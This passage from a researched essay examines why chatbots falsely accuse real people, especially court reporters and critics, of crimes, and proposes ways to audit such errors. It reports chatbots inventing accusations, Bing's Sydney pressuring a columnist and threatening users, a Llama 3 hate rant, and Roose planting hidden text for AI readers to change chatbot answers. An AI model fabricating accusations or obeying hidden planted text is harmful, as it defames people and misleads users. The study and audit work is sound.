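People who study or oppose harms may face no special risk, and models may make things up about anyone whose life is thinly documented. Kalai and colleagues give the best theoretical case for this. Their result about birthdays uses the share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training data to estimate how much is missing from that data, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. By the same method, a birdwatcher who has logged 100 birds, 20 of them from species logged only once, should expect roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be a new species.

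For a model that has only been pre-trained, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any of the questions, N is the number of training examples and δ is the calibration error. With birthdays, a billion examples and an s of 20%, the two middle terms come to about half a percentage point each. The model will then get at least 19% of birthdays wrong, less δ.

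Tests that reward guessing are the norm. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a stated confidence threshold. If a right answer earns one point, a guess with probability p of being right is then worth on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

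which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and a guess with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points. They add that the ideal penalty might reflect the harm a mistake does, but consider this impractical because the harm differs from one question to the next. A test with a uniform penalty therefore treats a false conviction like a wrong birthday.

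Wang and Song observed a similar effect from instructions in the prompt. When they promised a bonus for every specific label, models' use of remembered facts that the passage did not support rose by 12.4 percentage points.

This account predicts many mistakes about Varnholt, because her name may appear in 500 documents while her birthplace and education appear in one or none. But it doesn't predict more mistakes about her than about the gardening columnist, whose life is just as thinly documented.

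If a model that lacks a fact falls back on similar text, as Badhe and colleagues argue, then its guesses about Varnholt will draw on text about crime. The lack of facts about her could explain why the model guesses, and co-occurrence could explain why it guesses a crime. The two accounts would then mostly complement each other. Both would still differ from a case in which the model has learned that she is a reporter but fails to apply that fact.

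Research on hallucination often cannot distinguish these situations. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) surveyed 24 researchers who had written papers on the subject, and 19 of them ranked the distinction between a model lacking a fact and misapplying it as the most important. It also audited 91 papers, 15% of which concluded that models needed outside knowledge. Most of those papers had not checked whether the error went away with different wording, instructions or settings.

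### Misread pages

A chatbot that searches the web could also make the accusation by misreading what it finds. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested AI tools on questions about documents and found hallucinations in 40% of responses from ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% of those from Google's NotebookLM. The tools added unsupported analysis and turned attributed opinions into plain statements of fact, but they did not invent people or get numbers wrong. A tool that summarises a scholar's article about an extremist's opinion could therefore leave out whose opinion it is.

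A related mistake is to answer when the retrieved page does not contain the answer. In one example from Leung and colleagues, a user asked how much money a company had raised in December 2018. The system found text about 2018 that did not mention fundraising and answered anyway. Similarly, a search for Varnholt might return twenty of her court reports and no page about her.

The search results for Martin Bernklau were also strange. One Copilot answer reproduced by The Decoder linked to videos about the opening of a Hitler museum, the Nuremberg trials and a footballer singing the national anthem, and only the fourth video was Bernklau's. Copilot gave this answer after the scandal and described it accurately, so the answer doesn't show what Copilot retrieved when it accused him, only that a search for his name could return material about notorious crimes.

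Misreading would weaken the second premise as an explanation, but the conclusion could still be true. A search for a court reporter finds crime stories, while a search for a gardening columnist finds advice on roses. If the model misreads both equally often, it will still accuse the reporter of a crime more often.

### Who finds out

The known cases may also reflect who discovers errors more than who suffers them. Bernklau looked himself up, recognised the trials and knew how to interest other journalists. A chatbot accusing a court reporter of the crimes he covered is also unusually newsworthy.

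As an invented example, suppose that a chatbot falsely accuses 20 of 1,000 court reporters and 20 of 1,000 gardening columnists. Ten of the accused reporters look themselves up, and newspapers cover five of them. Four of the accused columnists look themselves up, and newspapers cover one. The public record then contains five reporters for every columnist, although both groups face the same risk.

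A different way of collecting cases gives a different mixture. 蕃新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, lists five legal disputes over AI accusations, and only Brian Hood's is a role reversal. The American activist Robby Starbuck brought two of the others, first against Meta, which settled, and then against Google. He alleged that Meta's AI had placed him at the Capitol riot of January 2021 and that Google's had accused him of sexual assault. The solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google over an AI summary that allegedly said Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company, and the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI. This list is no better as a sample, because it favours people with the money and determination to take legal action.

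Co-occurrence explanations are also easy to find once a case is known. ChatGPT accused Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights organisation he had never worked for. Simon Thorne, writing for Nieman Lab, suggests that Walters and the organisation had become statistically linked because they had similar aims. That may be right, but an explanation that fits both a court reporter and a radio host does not show that court reporters are at special risk.

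Selective reporting could make accusations against reporters look common, but it would not make Copilot produce details of several cases that Bernklau had covered. Although his search for the judge was a single search with one witness, it is also harder to dismiss, because he chose the name based on the judge's profession before he knew what Copilot would produce.

### Four invented people

The accounts make different predictions about different people. Besides Varnholt, examples include a famous scholar of extremism with an encyclopedia entry, a whistleblower whose name appears in a few articles, and a security expert whose name criminals have put in their malware's code.

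| Person | Trained-in co-occurrence | Rare facts and guessing | Misread pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court reporter | High risk, for crimes she covered | Many mistakes about her life, as for any columnist | High risk if the search finds only her reports |
| Extremism scholar | Low risk, despite very high counts | Few mistakes about well-known facts | Low risk of role reversal, more of misattributed opinions |
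| Whistleblower | Unclear, because there is little text to learn from | A refusal or an invented life | Low risk if the search finds an article that states the role |
| Security expert | High risk if text seldom explains why his name is there | Few invented facts, but the model may copy false claims | High risk if a page shows the code without explaining it |

Varnholt is the most useful of the four for deciding between the explanations. If co-occurrence in the training data is the cause, the accusations should match her trials and continue with web search off. If the model only misreads pages, the accusations should stop when web search is off. If it guesses because it lacks facts, it should make as many mistakes about the columnist as about Varnholt, though fewer of them may involve crime. Varnholt is also the sort of person who would look herself up and write about the result, so if reporting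 is selective, cases like hers should be over-represented in the news.

The scholar may be at less risk than co-occurrence alone would suggest. Her name probably appears near words such as "terrorist" far more often than Varnholt's appears near "embezzlement", but the encyclopedia entry and hundreds of introductions identify her as someone who studies extremists, and Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get frequently repeated facts wrong. Many people ask about her, so somebody would probably notice a false accusation quickly. If no such cases come to light, that is some evidence that they are rare.

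The predictions are least certain for the whistleblower. A few articles may leave no usable trace in the model's weights, in which case the model should decline to answer. If it does answer, it may describe the person as a typical member of the group they seem to belong to. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes how models often lump rarely mentioned people together, which makes it harder to reproduce what is unique about any of them. Here the group would be managers at a company that paid bribes, and the unique detail would be that this manager reported the bribes. Few people would ask about the whistleblower, so a false accusation could go unnoticed for years.

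Varnholt, the security expert, differs from the others because the criminals created the co-occurrence on purpose by putting his name in their code. The convention that the person named at the top of a text wrote it should protect him, but here it implicates him, because a name in a program's code usually identifies its author. If the criminals signed the malware with his name, the training corpus may contain a false statement that he wrote it. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and note that models can reproduce errors from their training data, although post-training reduces some of them. A model that accused him could then be repeating the criminals' lie accurately, without confusing his role.

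## How to test whether a model makes such errors

To find out why a model accused the invented security expert of writing malware, a researcher would first search the training corpus for pages that say he did. This is possible only for the few models whose developers publish their training data. For the leading commercial models, outsiders have to ask the model questions and infer the cause from its answers.

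### Searching the training data

A corpus audit counts how often a person's name appears in the training data and lists which words appear with it. The simplest audit searches for the name as a string of characters. This search misses passages that call the person "she" or "the whistleblower". It also counts other people with the same name, which probably inflated some of Kang and Choi's counts.

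*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more accurate way to search a corpus of English Wikipedia articles with 3.6 billion tokens. The software gives each person, place or organisation a unique identifier and attaches it to every mention it can find. Hyperlinks identify what some mentions refer to almost with certainty, because human editors added them. An entity linker uses the surrounding words to determine whether "Buffalo" means the city or the football team. Another program connects expressions such as "the team" or "his hometown" to a name elsewhere in the article.

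An AI judge checked samples of the passages that each search found. In searches that used the identifiers, more than 97% of the sampled passages were about the right subject, even when the search returned a great many. The share was 84% for an exact search for the subject's main name and 27% for a looser search that included nicknames and ignored capital letters.

Gottesman and colleagues also trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on this corpus. The number of passages mentioning both a question's subject and its answer predicted the models' accuracy better than the number mentioning either one, or than the subject's popularity on Wikipedia. Among facts with many such passages, the ones the largest model got right had a slightly higher share of passages that named both explicitly. If the same holds for roles, a model may learn less about an informant whom most articles call "a former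 manager".

This search finds which people and subjects appear together, but it does not record the person's role. An audit for role reversal would have to add the role, which could be done by having readers label the person in a sample of passages that mention both a person and a crime. The labels could be culprit, reporter, informant, victim or something else. Readers should see the text as it was after the developer cleaned it, since cleaning may have removed the bylines. Finding passages about local reporters would take extra work, because the entity linker chooses among subjects with Wikipedia entries and most local reporters have none.

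A corpus audit can measure how often a name and a crime appear together and how often the text explains why, but it can't show whether the model will produce false accusations.

### Tracing an accusation to its source

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction, from the model's answer to the training data. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo-2-32B-Instruct for word-for-word matches with the answer, keeps the longest and most unusual matches, and shows up to ten documents for each. The process takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

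Suppose OLMo accused the court reporter Ilse Varnholt of embezzlement. If the tool found the same sentence on a web page, the model may have been repeating someone else's false claim. If it found nothing, the claim might still be in the corpus in different words. Many matches would not help, because a phrase like "was sentenced to four years in prison" appears in countless court reports. Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting a matching document as a cause of the answer.

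Role reversals are especially hard to trace this way, because the model has put the reporter's name where the training text has the defendant's. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a similar problem in computer code with renamed variables and other elements. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below another method at ranking the true source near the top. Each changed name broke a long match into short ones found in many documents.

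An auditor can also test indirectly what a secret corpus contains. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, picked 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state-coordinated news and gave commercial models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, so those phrases were probably in their training data. An auditor could try this with distinctive sentences from Varnholt's articles. A correct completion would suggest that the article was in the corpus, though not that her byline was. A failure would be very weak evidence that the article was absent, since models memorise only a small part of their training text.

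### Asking the model questions

An output audit puts questions to the model and counts the false associations in its answers. The form of the question matters a good deal:

| Form | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | Who is Ilse Varnholt? | It resembles what real users ask. | Accusations may be rare, so the audit needs many answers. |
| Forced choice | Was Varnholt the reporter or the defendant in the hospital trial? | It is easy to grade. | The question supplies the crime and both roles. |
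| False premise | How long was Varnholt's prison sentence? | It shows whether the model corrects an accusation. | The accusation comes from the user. |

Only the open question measures how often a model accuses someone unprompted, as Copilot did when Martin Bernklau entered his name and town. The other two show what the model does once an accusation is in the conversation. Forced choices also need to be asked with the options in both orders, as in the country comparisons by Chan and colleagues, because models can choose an option based on its position.

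An auditor should repeat each question many times in fresh conversations, because errors like the one about Brian Hood do not appear every time.

The auditor should also ask the model each question with retrieval off and with retrieval on, to separate errors in what the model learned in training from misreadings of web pages. The auditor has to save the fetched pages. People whose cases are already famous are poor subjects for the test with retrieval on, because searching for their names now brings up articles about the error.

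The language of the question can also affect the results, because a reporter's work may exist almost entirely in one language. An audit of German court reporters that used only English questions could miss most of what a model has learned about them.

### The private-person test of Apertus 1.5

In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe using false premises to test their models before release. They considered a user who looks up a real private person and receives damaging information that is partly wrong. With a two-stage prompt, they tried to get the model to invent details of a lawsuit that never took place. They also looked for biographies that were accurate enough to identify the person but wrong about their life.

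The team ran the test in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian, in Cyrillic script, as a low-resource language, meaning one with relatively little training text. The models almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian.

The weak defamation result in Serbian seems more likely to come from safety training that had not fully carried over to Serbian than from a stronger association between people and lawsuits in that language. In Serbian, the same models also failed to warn users consistently about harmful health advice and refused fewer requests about weapons, so the weakness is probably not specific to defamation.

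Xu and colleagues don't report how many names, prompts or errors these results involved, so nobody can calculate an error rate. But the models and their training data are public, so another team could repeat the test with hundreds of names, then search that data for the people accused in the models' output.

### Having a model rate its own description

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked open questions in a way that still produced answers that are easy to count. They first gave the model a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." Then, in a new conversation, they showed the same model its description, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". In their example, Claude rated its own description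 as neutral.

They did this with 19 models and 3,991 politically relevant people, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. The models are now out of date, but the study shows that a large audit of named people is practical.

The ratings depended on both the model's origin and the language. Most of the people whom American models described much more favourably in English than Chinese models did in Chinese were Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the language "matters quite a bit" (*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, 2026). People who oppose a government may therefore come across quite differently depending on which model a user asks and in which language.

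An audit of false associations would need a different question in the second step. The auditor could ask whether the text presents the person as having committed, reported on, exposed or suffered a crime. The tone of the text doesn't answer this, since a model can describe a politician very negatively without accusing her of a crime, or falsely mention a conviction in an otherwise admiring biography. It would also be better to use a different model for this step, since the model that wrote a false sentence may misread it in the same way.

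An audit of false associations would have to drop one of Buyl and colleagues' quality checks. They compared each description with the person's Wikipedia summary to make sure that the model knew the person and had not confused them with somebody else. That was sensible for a study of opinions, but it could discard the descriptions that the audit is meant to find. Their selection of people was also unsuitable, because everyone on the list had a Wikipedia summary in all six languages, and hardly any local court reporters do.

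### Associations behind refusals

A model that declines to answer may still link the person to a crime, and the link can resurface when the user rephrases the question or the developer changes the safety training. Refusals can depend heavily on training, as the Apertus models show. Xu and colleagues tested them on difficult questions from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive caution. The smaller model refused 3.6% of the questions after the first stage of post-training and 81.5% in its final version, while the larger model's rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of these questions should be refused, and they are not about private people, so the figures don't explain the results of the defamation test. But the team also released the models' earlier versions, so anyone could run the defamation prompts on those.

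Staufer developed a measure that does not require the model to answer at all. It uses the probability that the model assigns to a sentence such as "Ilse Varnholt was convicted of embezzlement". The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is lower for more probable sentences. For a person h and a value v, such as a crime, the score is

s(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α × average of [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h̃, v)]

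Here h₀ is a generic subject such as "This person", the average is over people h̃ with similar names, and α sets how much weight the similar names get. The correction is necessary because a model may link certain names to certain crimes whoever the person is. With invented NLL values and α = 1, the calculation for Varnholt could look like this:

| Crime | NLL for "This person" | Average NLL for similar names | NLL for Varnholt | Score |
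|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embezzlement | 12 | 27 | 25 | 2 |
| Arson | 11 | 26 | 27 | −1 |

Arson is the more probable crime for a generic person, but embezzlement scores higher for Varnholt. If she covered embezzlement trials but no arson trials, and the same pattern held for many reporters, that would be evidence that the model had linked their names to the crimes in their articles.

Staufer applied the measure to 200 people and 15 models with 410 million to 70 billion parameters. He compared true values with false ones. The links were stronger in larger models and for people with more presence on the web. His set of 243 properties includes "convicted of", but he did not set out to test reporters or whistleblowers. The measure needs word probabilities, which are easy to get from open models and hard to get from many commercial ones.

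A high association score does not show that the model will accuse the person of the harm. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) makes the same point about hiring, where a model that links a surname to an elite university does not necessarily favour applicants with that surname. The auditor should also score the same sentence with "not" added, as Zhang and colleagues did in their experiment on invented cities, to check whether the model has learned more than which words go together.

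### A proposed matched comparison

An auditor could compare real court reporters with equally well-known writers in harmless fields. The design described here is a proposal. For each court reporter, the auditor would look for a gardening columnist or sports writer with

- about as many documents that contain the name in an open corpus
- a similar length of career and type of newspaper
- the same main language
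- a similar amount of biographical text, such as a staff profile or encyclopedia entry
- a name that is about as common.

The counts for a commercial model are secret, so the auditor would have to use counts from an open corpus instead. Models also split some names into tokens differently from others and process them differently. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) shows that these differences can affect tests based on names, even when the names match demographically, so the auditor should also compare how many tokens each name takes up.

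Testers would then ask the model the same open questions about everyone, with retrieval on and off. The test should also include a few people who really were convicted, as a check. If the model cannot describe them correctly, it may have too little information about crime in that region for the test to work.

If the reporters received more false accusations than the columnists, that would support the claim that reporters are at higher risk. It would not establish why, because a real reporter's name comes with a career's worth of articles, and matching cannot remove every other difference between her and a columnist. In the well-known labour-market experiments of this type, researchers avoided this problem by sending out invented CVs that differed only in the applicant's name.

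Comparing the reporters with one another would help to identify the cause of the errors. Suppose a model falsely accuses 30 reporters, and 18 of the accusations match a type of crime that the reporter covered. The auditor then compares each accusation with the types of crime covered by another reporter, chosen at random, and finds 6 matches. Chance would account for about 6 of the original 18 matches, and the other 12 would suggest that the errors draw on the reporters' own work.

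An auditor who compares several models, languages and crimes could easily find some difference by chance. Wang and Song guarded against this in their study of famous names by exploring one part of their data and settling on their analysis before they looked at the rest.

### How many answers are enough?

Suppose a model gives 300 independent answers about court reporters and none contains a false accusation. The true rate of false accusations could still be about 1%, because at that rate the chance of 300 clean answers is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, if n answers contain no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 3/n.

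Comparing two groups takes many more answers. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of independent answers per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 2% and 1%, the result is

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

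The number of answers needed depends heavily on the error rates being compared. About 280 answers per group would be enough to tell 5% from 1%, but telling 0.2% from 0.1% would take about 23,500 per group.

Repeated answers about one person are not independent. If a model has accused Varnholt once, it is more likely to do so again. With m answers per person and a correlation of ρ between them, the auditor has to multiply the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 20 answers per person and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The audit then needs about 15,500 answers per group, or about 775 people. Other numbers of answers per person give these totals:

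| Answers per person | People per group | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,315 | 2,315 |
| 5 | 1,020 | 5,100 |
| 20 | 775 | 15,500 |
| 100 | 710 | 71,000 |

Collecting more than about 20 answers per person adds little, because more answers about the same people can't substitute for testing more people. The same correction weakens the reassuring result above. If the 300 clean answers concern only 15 people, with 20 answers each, they count as about 45 independent answers, and the true error rate could be as high as 6 or 7%.

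The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, since nobody appears to have measured it for accusations. If it were 0.6, the audit would need about 1,435 people per group. Refusals would make the audit larger still, because a model may leave half of the questions unanswered.

An auditor could probably find 775 court reporters by searching several countries. Finding 775 whistleblowers with comparable coverage would be much harder, so an audit of whistleblowers might detect only large differences.

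### A proposed causal test

Another proposed test would train a model on articles about invented people. This would avoid the main weakness of the matched comparison, because the researchers could assign the roles at random. They would write several thousand news articles about invented crimes, each with two invented names, one for the reporter in the byline and one for the culprit. They would train one copy of an open model on these articles and a second copy on the same articles with the two names swapped. Each name would then belong to a reporter in one copy's training articles and to a culprit in the other's, and the rest of the text would be identical.

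Testers should also train both copies on gardening articles with invented bylines, to measure how often the model generates random accusations. Some of the crime articles could end with a line stating that the author covers the courts.

A model that learned only which names and words appear in the same document would accuse reporters and culprits equally often, while one that learned their roles would accuse only the culprits. If the model accused the reporters more often than the gardening columnists, but stopped when the closing line explained the reporters' job, the cause would be co-occurrence combined with the failure to state their role. The researchers could add informants whose role appears in the body of the article, and vary the number of articles per person from ten to several thousand.

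Chan and colleagues also trained models from scratch on altered text, but their models had only 163 million parameters. The models never learned to compare countries' areas from natural text alone, and needed artificial examples of the task. A model of that size might not learn what a byline means either. It would be better to continue training a larger open model whose training data already included millions of bylines.

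Waight and colleagues did this with a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They trained copies of it on news scripted by the Chinese government, on other state-controlled news about the same topics and dates, or on random Chinese web pages. A copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other state-controlled news had a weaker effect, so the scripting itself mattered, not only the topic. Waight and colleagues then gave each copy ordinary post-training. A test of false accusations should include this step, to check whether post-training safeguards prevent them.

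The articles could be synthetic documents. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses documents of this kind to implant false facts, but here every article would be true within its invented world.

Even a clear result would apply directly only to the model in the experiment. Training on a few thousand articles in one session differs from training on a handful scattered through trillions of tokens, and the data about a real reporter may also include a profile page, a social media account and mentions by colleagues. Waight and colleagues combined this kind of experiment with searches of open corpora, tests of memorisation and questions to commercial models, because they considered no single piece of evidence decisive. A study of false accusations would need a similar combination.

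### Grading errors and changing models

At 15,500 answers per group, an auditor will probably have to use a language model to grade most of them. Grading errors can then produce the very difference that the audit is looking for. Suppose that a model falsely accuses 1% of people in both groups and that the grader catches 90% of the accusations. The grader also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers about court reporters, because they mention crimes, but only 0.1% of those about gardening columnists. The audit would then report

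- court reporters: 0.9 × 1% + 1% × 99% ≈ 1.9%
- gardening columnists: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1% × 99% ≈ 1.0%

The reporters would seem to be at almost twice the risk even though the true rates were equal. This is a realistic danger, since GPT-4 often confused mention with use when Gligorić and colleagues tested it. People should therefore check every flagged answer and a random sample of the unflagged answers from both groups.

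A grader may also fill gaps in the answer with remembered facts about the person. If it has learned that Varnholt is a journalist, it may treat "she was involved in the embezzlement case" as harmless, although a stranger would not. Wang and Song removed this effect in their labelling task by replacing names with a neutral placeholder. A one-sentence reminder that the person might share a name with somebody famous also worked. Both methods had side effects when the models labelled gender, which matters less here. In the same study, warning the models that their labels would be checked against experts' and that inaccurate annotators would be removed increased the use of remembered facts by 8.7 percentage points, so a grader's instructions should not include this kind of pressure.

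Someone has to check separately whether each accusation is true, using reliable records rather than the grader's memory, because a few of the people in any large sample will really have been convicted of something.

Commercial models also change, sometimes without notice. An auditor who asks about the reporters in March and the columnists in May may be comparing two versions of the model. Mixing the groups and asking about both on the same days avoids this. Open models don't have this problem, because anyone can keep a copy of the exact version tested. Waight and colleagues repeated three of their six studies with the newest models available at publication, and an audit of accusations should also plan for a second round. Developers can fix the names in a published audit one by one, as OpenAI apparently did with Hood's, so the second round needs names that were not in the first.

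### Risks to the people in the test

An audit that finds a 1% error rate in 31,000 answers has produced about 310 false accusations against real people. If the researchers published the accusations, chatbots could find and repeat them, as Bing did with the one in Jonathan Turley's op-ed. Researchers should publish error rates and invented examples, restrict access to the answers, and keep real names out of any public dataset.

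Questions with a false premise carry an extra risk because researchers write the accusation themselves and send it to a company that may store it or use it for training. Researchers can reduce this risk by running open models on their own computers or by asking about invented people. Tracing tools can also cause harm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace may make personal information in the training data easier to find.

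Asking people for consent would be fairer to them, but those who agree may differ from those who don't. People who have already found an accusation against themselves have more reason to volunteer, and including them would raise the measured rate. One compromise is to invite a random sample and report how many people in each group declined. The researchers could also offer to show participants the models' output about them privately, so they can ask the companies for a correction.

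## What this means for people who publicly criticize AI

People who criticize AI companies mostly write about software, business and risk, so their names seldom appear near words for crimes. If models make false accusations because names and crimes appear together in the training data, an essayist who thinks chatbots are overrated should run a lower risk than a court reporter. The risk should be higher for critics who investigate a specific harm. For example, the name of someone who documents how criminals use image generators to make child abuse material may appear beside that crime in hundreds of documents.

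Suppose an invented researcher, Corin Aldersea, published a study of a chatbot that gave teenagers advice on self-harm. If he asked another chatbot about himself, it might claim that he built the harmful chatbot, which would be both a factual error and a role reversal. It might instead call him a tiresome attention-seeker, which is hostile but contains little that anyone could check. Or it might describe him as a critic of the company behind the harmful chatbot, which is accurate even if he would rather a future employer didn't read it.

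People can check a chatbot's factual claims about them against records, but they can judge whether its tone is hostile only by comparing it with the tone of its answers about similar people. Hardly anyone does this before concluding that the chatbot is biased against them.

### Kevin Roose and the hostile answers

The best-known story about chatbots and a critic is mainly about tone. On Valentine's Day 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, had a two-hour conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing, which called itself Sydney. In *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose describes it as the strangest first date of his life. The chatbot told him it loved him and insisted that he did not love his wife. According to the list of press reports in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat*, Roose's article about the conversation appeared on 16 February.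 Many other outlets wrote about it.

For months afterwards, readers sent Roose screenshots in which other chatbots seemed hostile when his name came up. Longreads reprints his description of the most extreme example. A user asked a version of Meta's Llama 3, "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" It produced a bitter rant several paragraphs long that ended with "I hate Kevin Roose." Llama 3 had no connection with Bing, and Meta released it more than a year after the Sydney conversation.

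Roose thought that developers had collected stories about Sydney from the web and trained other models on them. Those models, he believed, had learned to associate him with Sydney's downfall and therefore, in his words, "saw me as a threat". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared Roose's situation to Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a powerful AI that keeps track of its enemies and punishes them.

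He then tried to change the answers. He approached Profound, a company that analyses how chatbots respond to brand names, according to Bjarnason's *The LLM honeymoon phase is about to end*. He also spoke to Aounon Kumar and Himabindu Lakkaraju, two researchers who had moved fictitious coffee machines up a chatbot's recommendations by adding specially constructed text to the product pages. Experts advised him to put favourable information on websites that chatbots often use as sources, according to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*. He also added text for AI models to his own website, hidden from human visitors.

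Within days, chatbots were praising Roose and leaving out the earlier negative coverage unless a user asked about it. As a test, he had included a false statement that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT repeated it but described it as humorous and untrue. Roose published the results in *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (The New York Times, 30 August 2024). He acknowledged that the improvement might have been a coincidence, though the difference felt significant to him.

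The moon orphanages show that ChatGPT had access to his website. The speed of the change also suggests retrieval, because developers do not retrain all their models within days. The praise is therefore weak evidence of what caused the hostility. If Llama 3's rant came from what it learned in training, new text on a website would not have changed its weights.

Roose's claim that a model learned to link his name with stories about Sydney is plausible, because those stories were all over the web and very probably entered later training corpora. But a model could produce a rant without regarding him as a threat, simply because a rant fitted the text it had learned from and the question it had been asked.

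Bjarnason thinks the chatbots were imitating what people write about Roose online. He says hatred is the internet's most common response to Roose's name, but he offers no count, and most pages that contain a columnist's name are surely his own articles and links to them. A weaker version is more convincing. Many people have strong opinions about a famous columnist, and a chatbot asked how it feels about one is more likely to imitate opinionated text than a neutral biography. Bjarnason and Roose both explain the chatbots' answers by associations in text, but they disagree about which text mattered, and nobody has searched a training corpus to find out.

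The wording of the question probably contributed. "How do you feel" calls for an emotion, and "these days" suggests that something has happened between the chatbot and Roose. A user can also run Llama with altered weights or tell it to play a character, and either could produce a rant about almost anyone.

Chance and selection may account for much of the rest. Models give different answers to the same question, and a reader who got a bland answer about Roose had no reason to send him a screenshot. A fair test would have asked the same model the same question many times, swapping in the names of other technology columnists. Without such a test, his criticism of Bing is only a possible cause of the hostility. The models involved are also long out of date.

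There is better evidence that a chatbot can become hostile when the criticism is part of the conversation. Willison's list includes an Ars Technica report from 14 February 2023, with a headline saying that Bing's chatbot "loses its mind" when given one of the site's articles. According to *Sydney (Microsoft)*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, the chatbot also accused an Associated Press reporter of a murder in the 1990s, in retaliation for the agency's earlier reporting on it. If that account is right, criticism did contribute to a false claim about a critic. But retaliation is a human explanation, and there may be a simpler one, which is that a model tends to continue a quarrel already in the text it is given. Reporters were also not the only targets, as the chatbot threatened a philosophy professor, Seth Lazar, and insisted to another user that the year was still 2022.

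### Marietje Schaake and BlenderBot 3

In August 2022, Jen King, a researcher at Stanford, asked BlenderBot 3, an experimental chatbot from Meta, "Who is a terrorist?" It answered that this depended on whom one asked, and that according to some governments and two international organizations, Maria Renske Schaake was a terrorist. It then described her political career correctly. Schaake, a colleague of King's who goes by Marietje, had spent ten years in the European Parliament, where she worked on digital freedoms. She told The New York Times that she had never done anything remotely illegal and could not understand why the chatbot had used her full name, which she rarely uses.

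Meta said the model had combined two unrelated pieces of information into an incorrect sentence. The answer's wording gives this some support. The phrase "According to some governments and two international organizations" resembles how reference works describe armed groups whose status is disputed, and a biographical entry often opens with a full name that its subject never uses. If the model did join these two kinds of text, the error came from blending unrelated facts, not from a role reversal.

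Futurism suggested that Schaake's work on spyware and privacy might have caused the confusion, but offered no evidence. Schaake said her work had made her unpopular in places such as Iran, though she could think of no group that would call her a terrorist. Nothing shows that her criticism of technology companies contributed. King's question did not mention her, technology or Meta, and it prompted the model to name someone.

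The wording mattered here too. Stokel-Walker, in *'AI cannot be an excuse'*, reports that Meta supplied a screenshot of a similar conversation in which BlenderBot said that Schaake was not a terrorist and was a member of parliament in the Netherlands. When his publication, the Daily Dot, tried to recreate King's conversation, the chatbot declined to answer. It is also unclear whether the error came from training. Meta (2022) announced BlenderBot 3 as a chatbot that could search the internet, so it may have found one or both answers there.

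### Marsha Blackburn and Gemma

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had publicly criticized Google's AI before she discovered the accusation that made headlines. At a Senate hearing in 2025, she questioned a company representative about its open model Gemma. According to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), Gemma had fabricated news articles that linked her and the activist Robby Starbuck to false allegations of child abuse.

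She then found that Gemma also gave a false answer to the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" According to the answer, quoted in *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (Nusca, 2025), during a 1987 campaign for the state senate, a state trooper had accused Blackburn of pressuring him to obtain prescription drugs and of non-consensual acts. The answer included links to news articles that do not exist.

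Google responded that it had built Gemma for developers and researchers, not for consumers or for factual questions. WTMA, an American radio station, reports that Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive on a Thursday and that the company announced Gemma's removal from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, that Friday night. Developers could still download and use the model. In a second letter, on 21 November 2025, Blackburn wrote that Google had called such outputs unavoidable "hallucinations" that occur in all large language models.

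Her questions at the hearing almost certainly did not cause Gemma's answer. Google had already trained and released the model by then, and the invented links suggest that it was not drawing on real coverage of the hearing. Older criticism of the company could have been in the training data, but nobody has connected it with the accusation. The question put to Gemma already named the crime, much like the false-premise questions in an audit.

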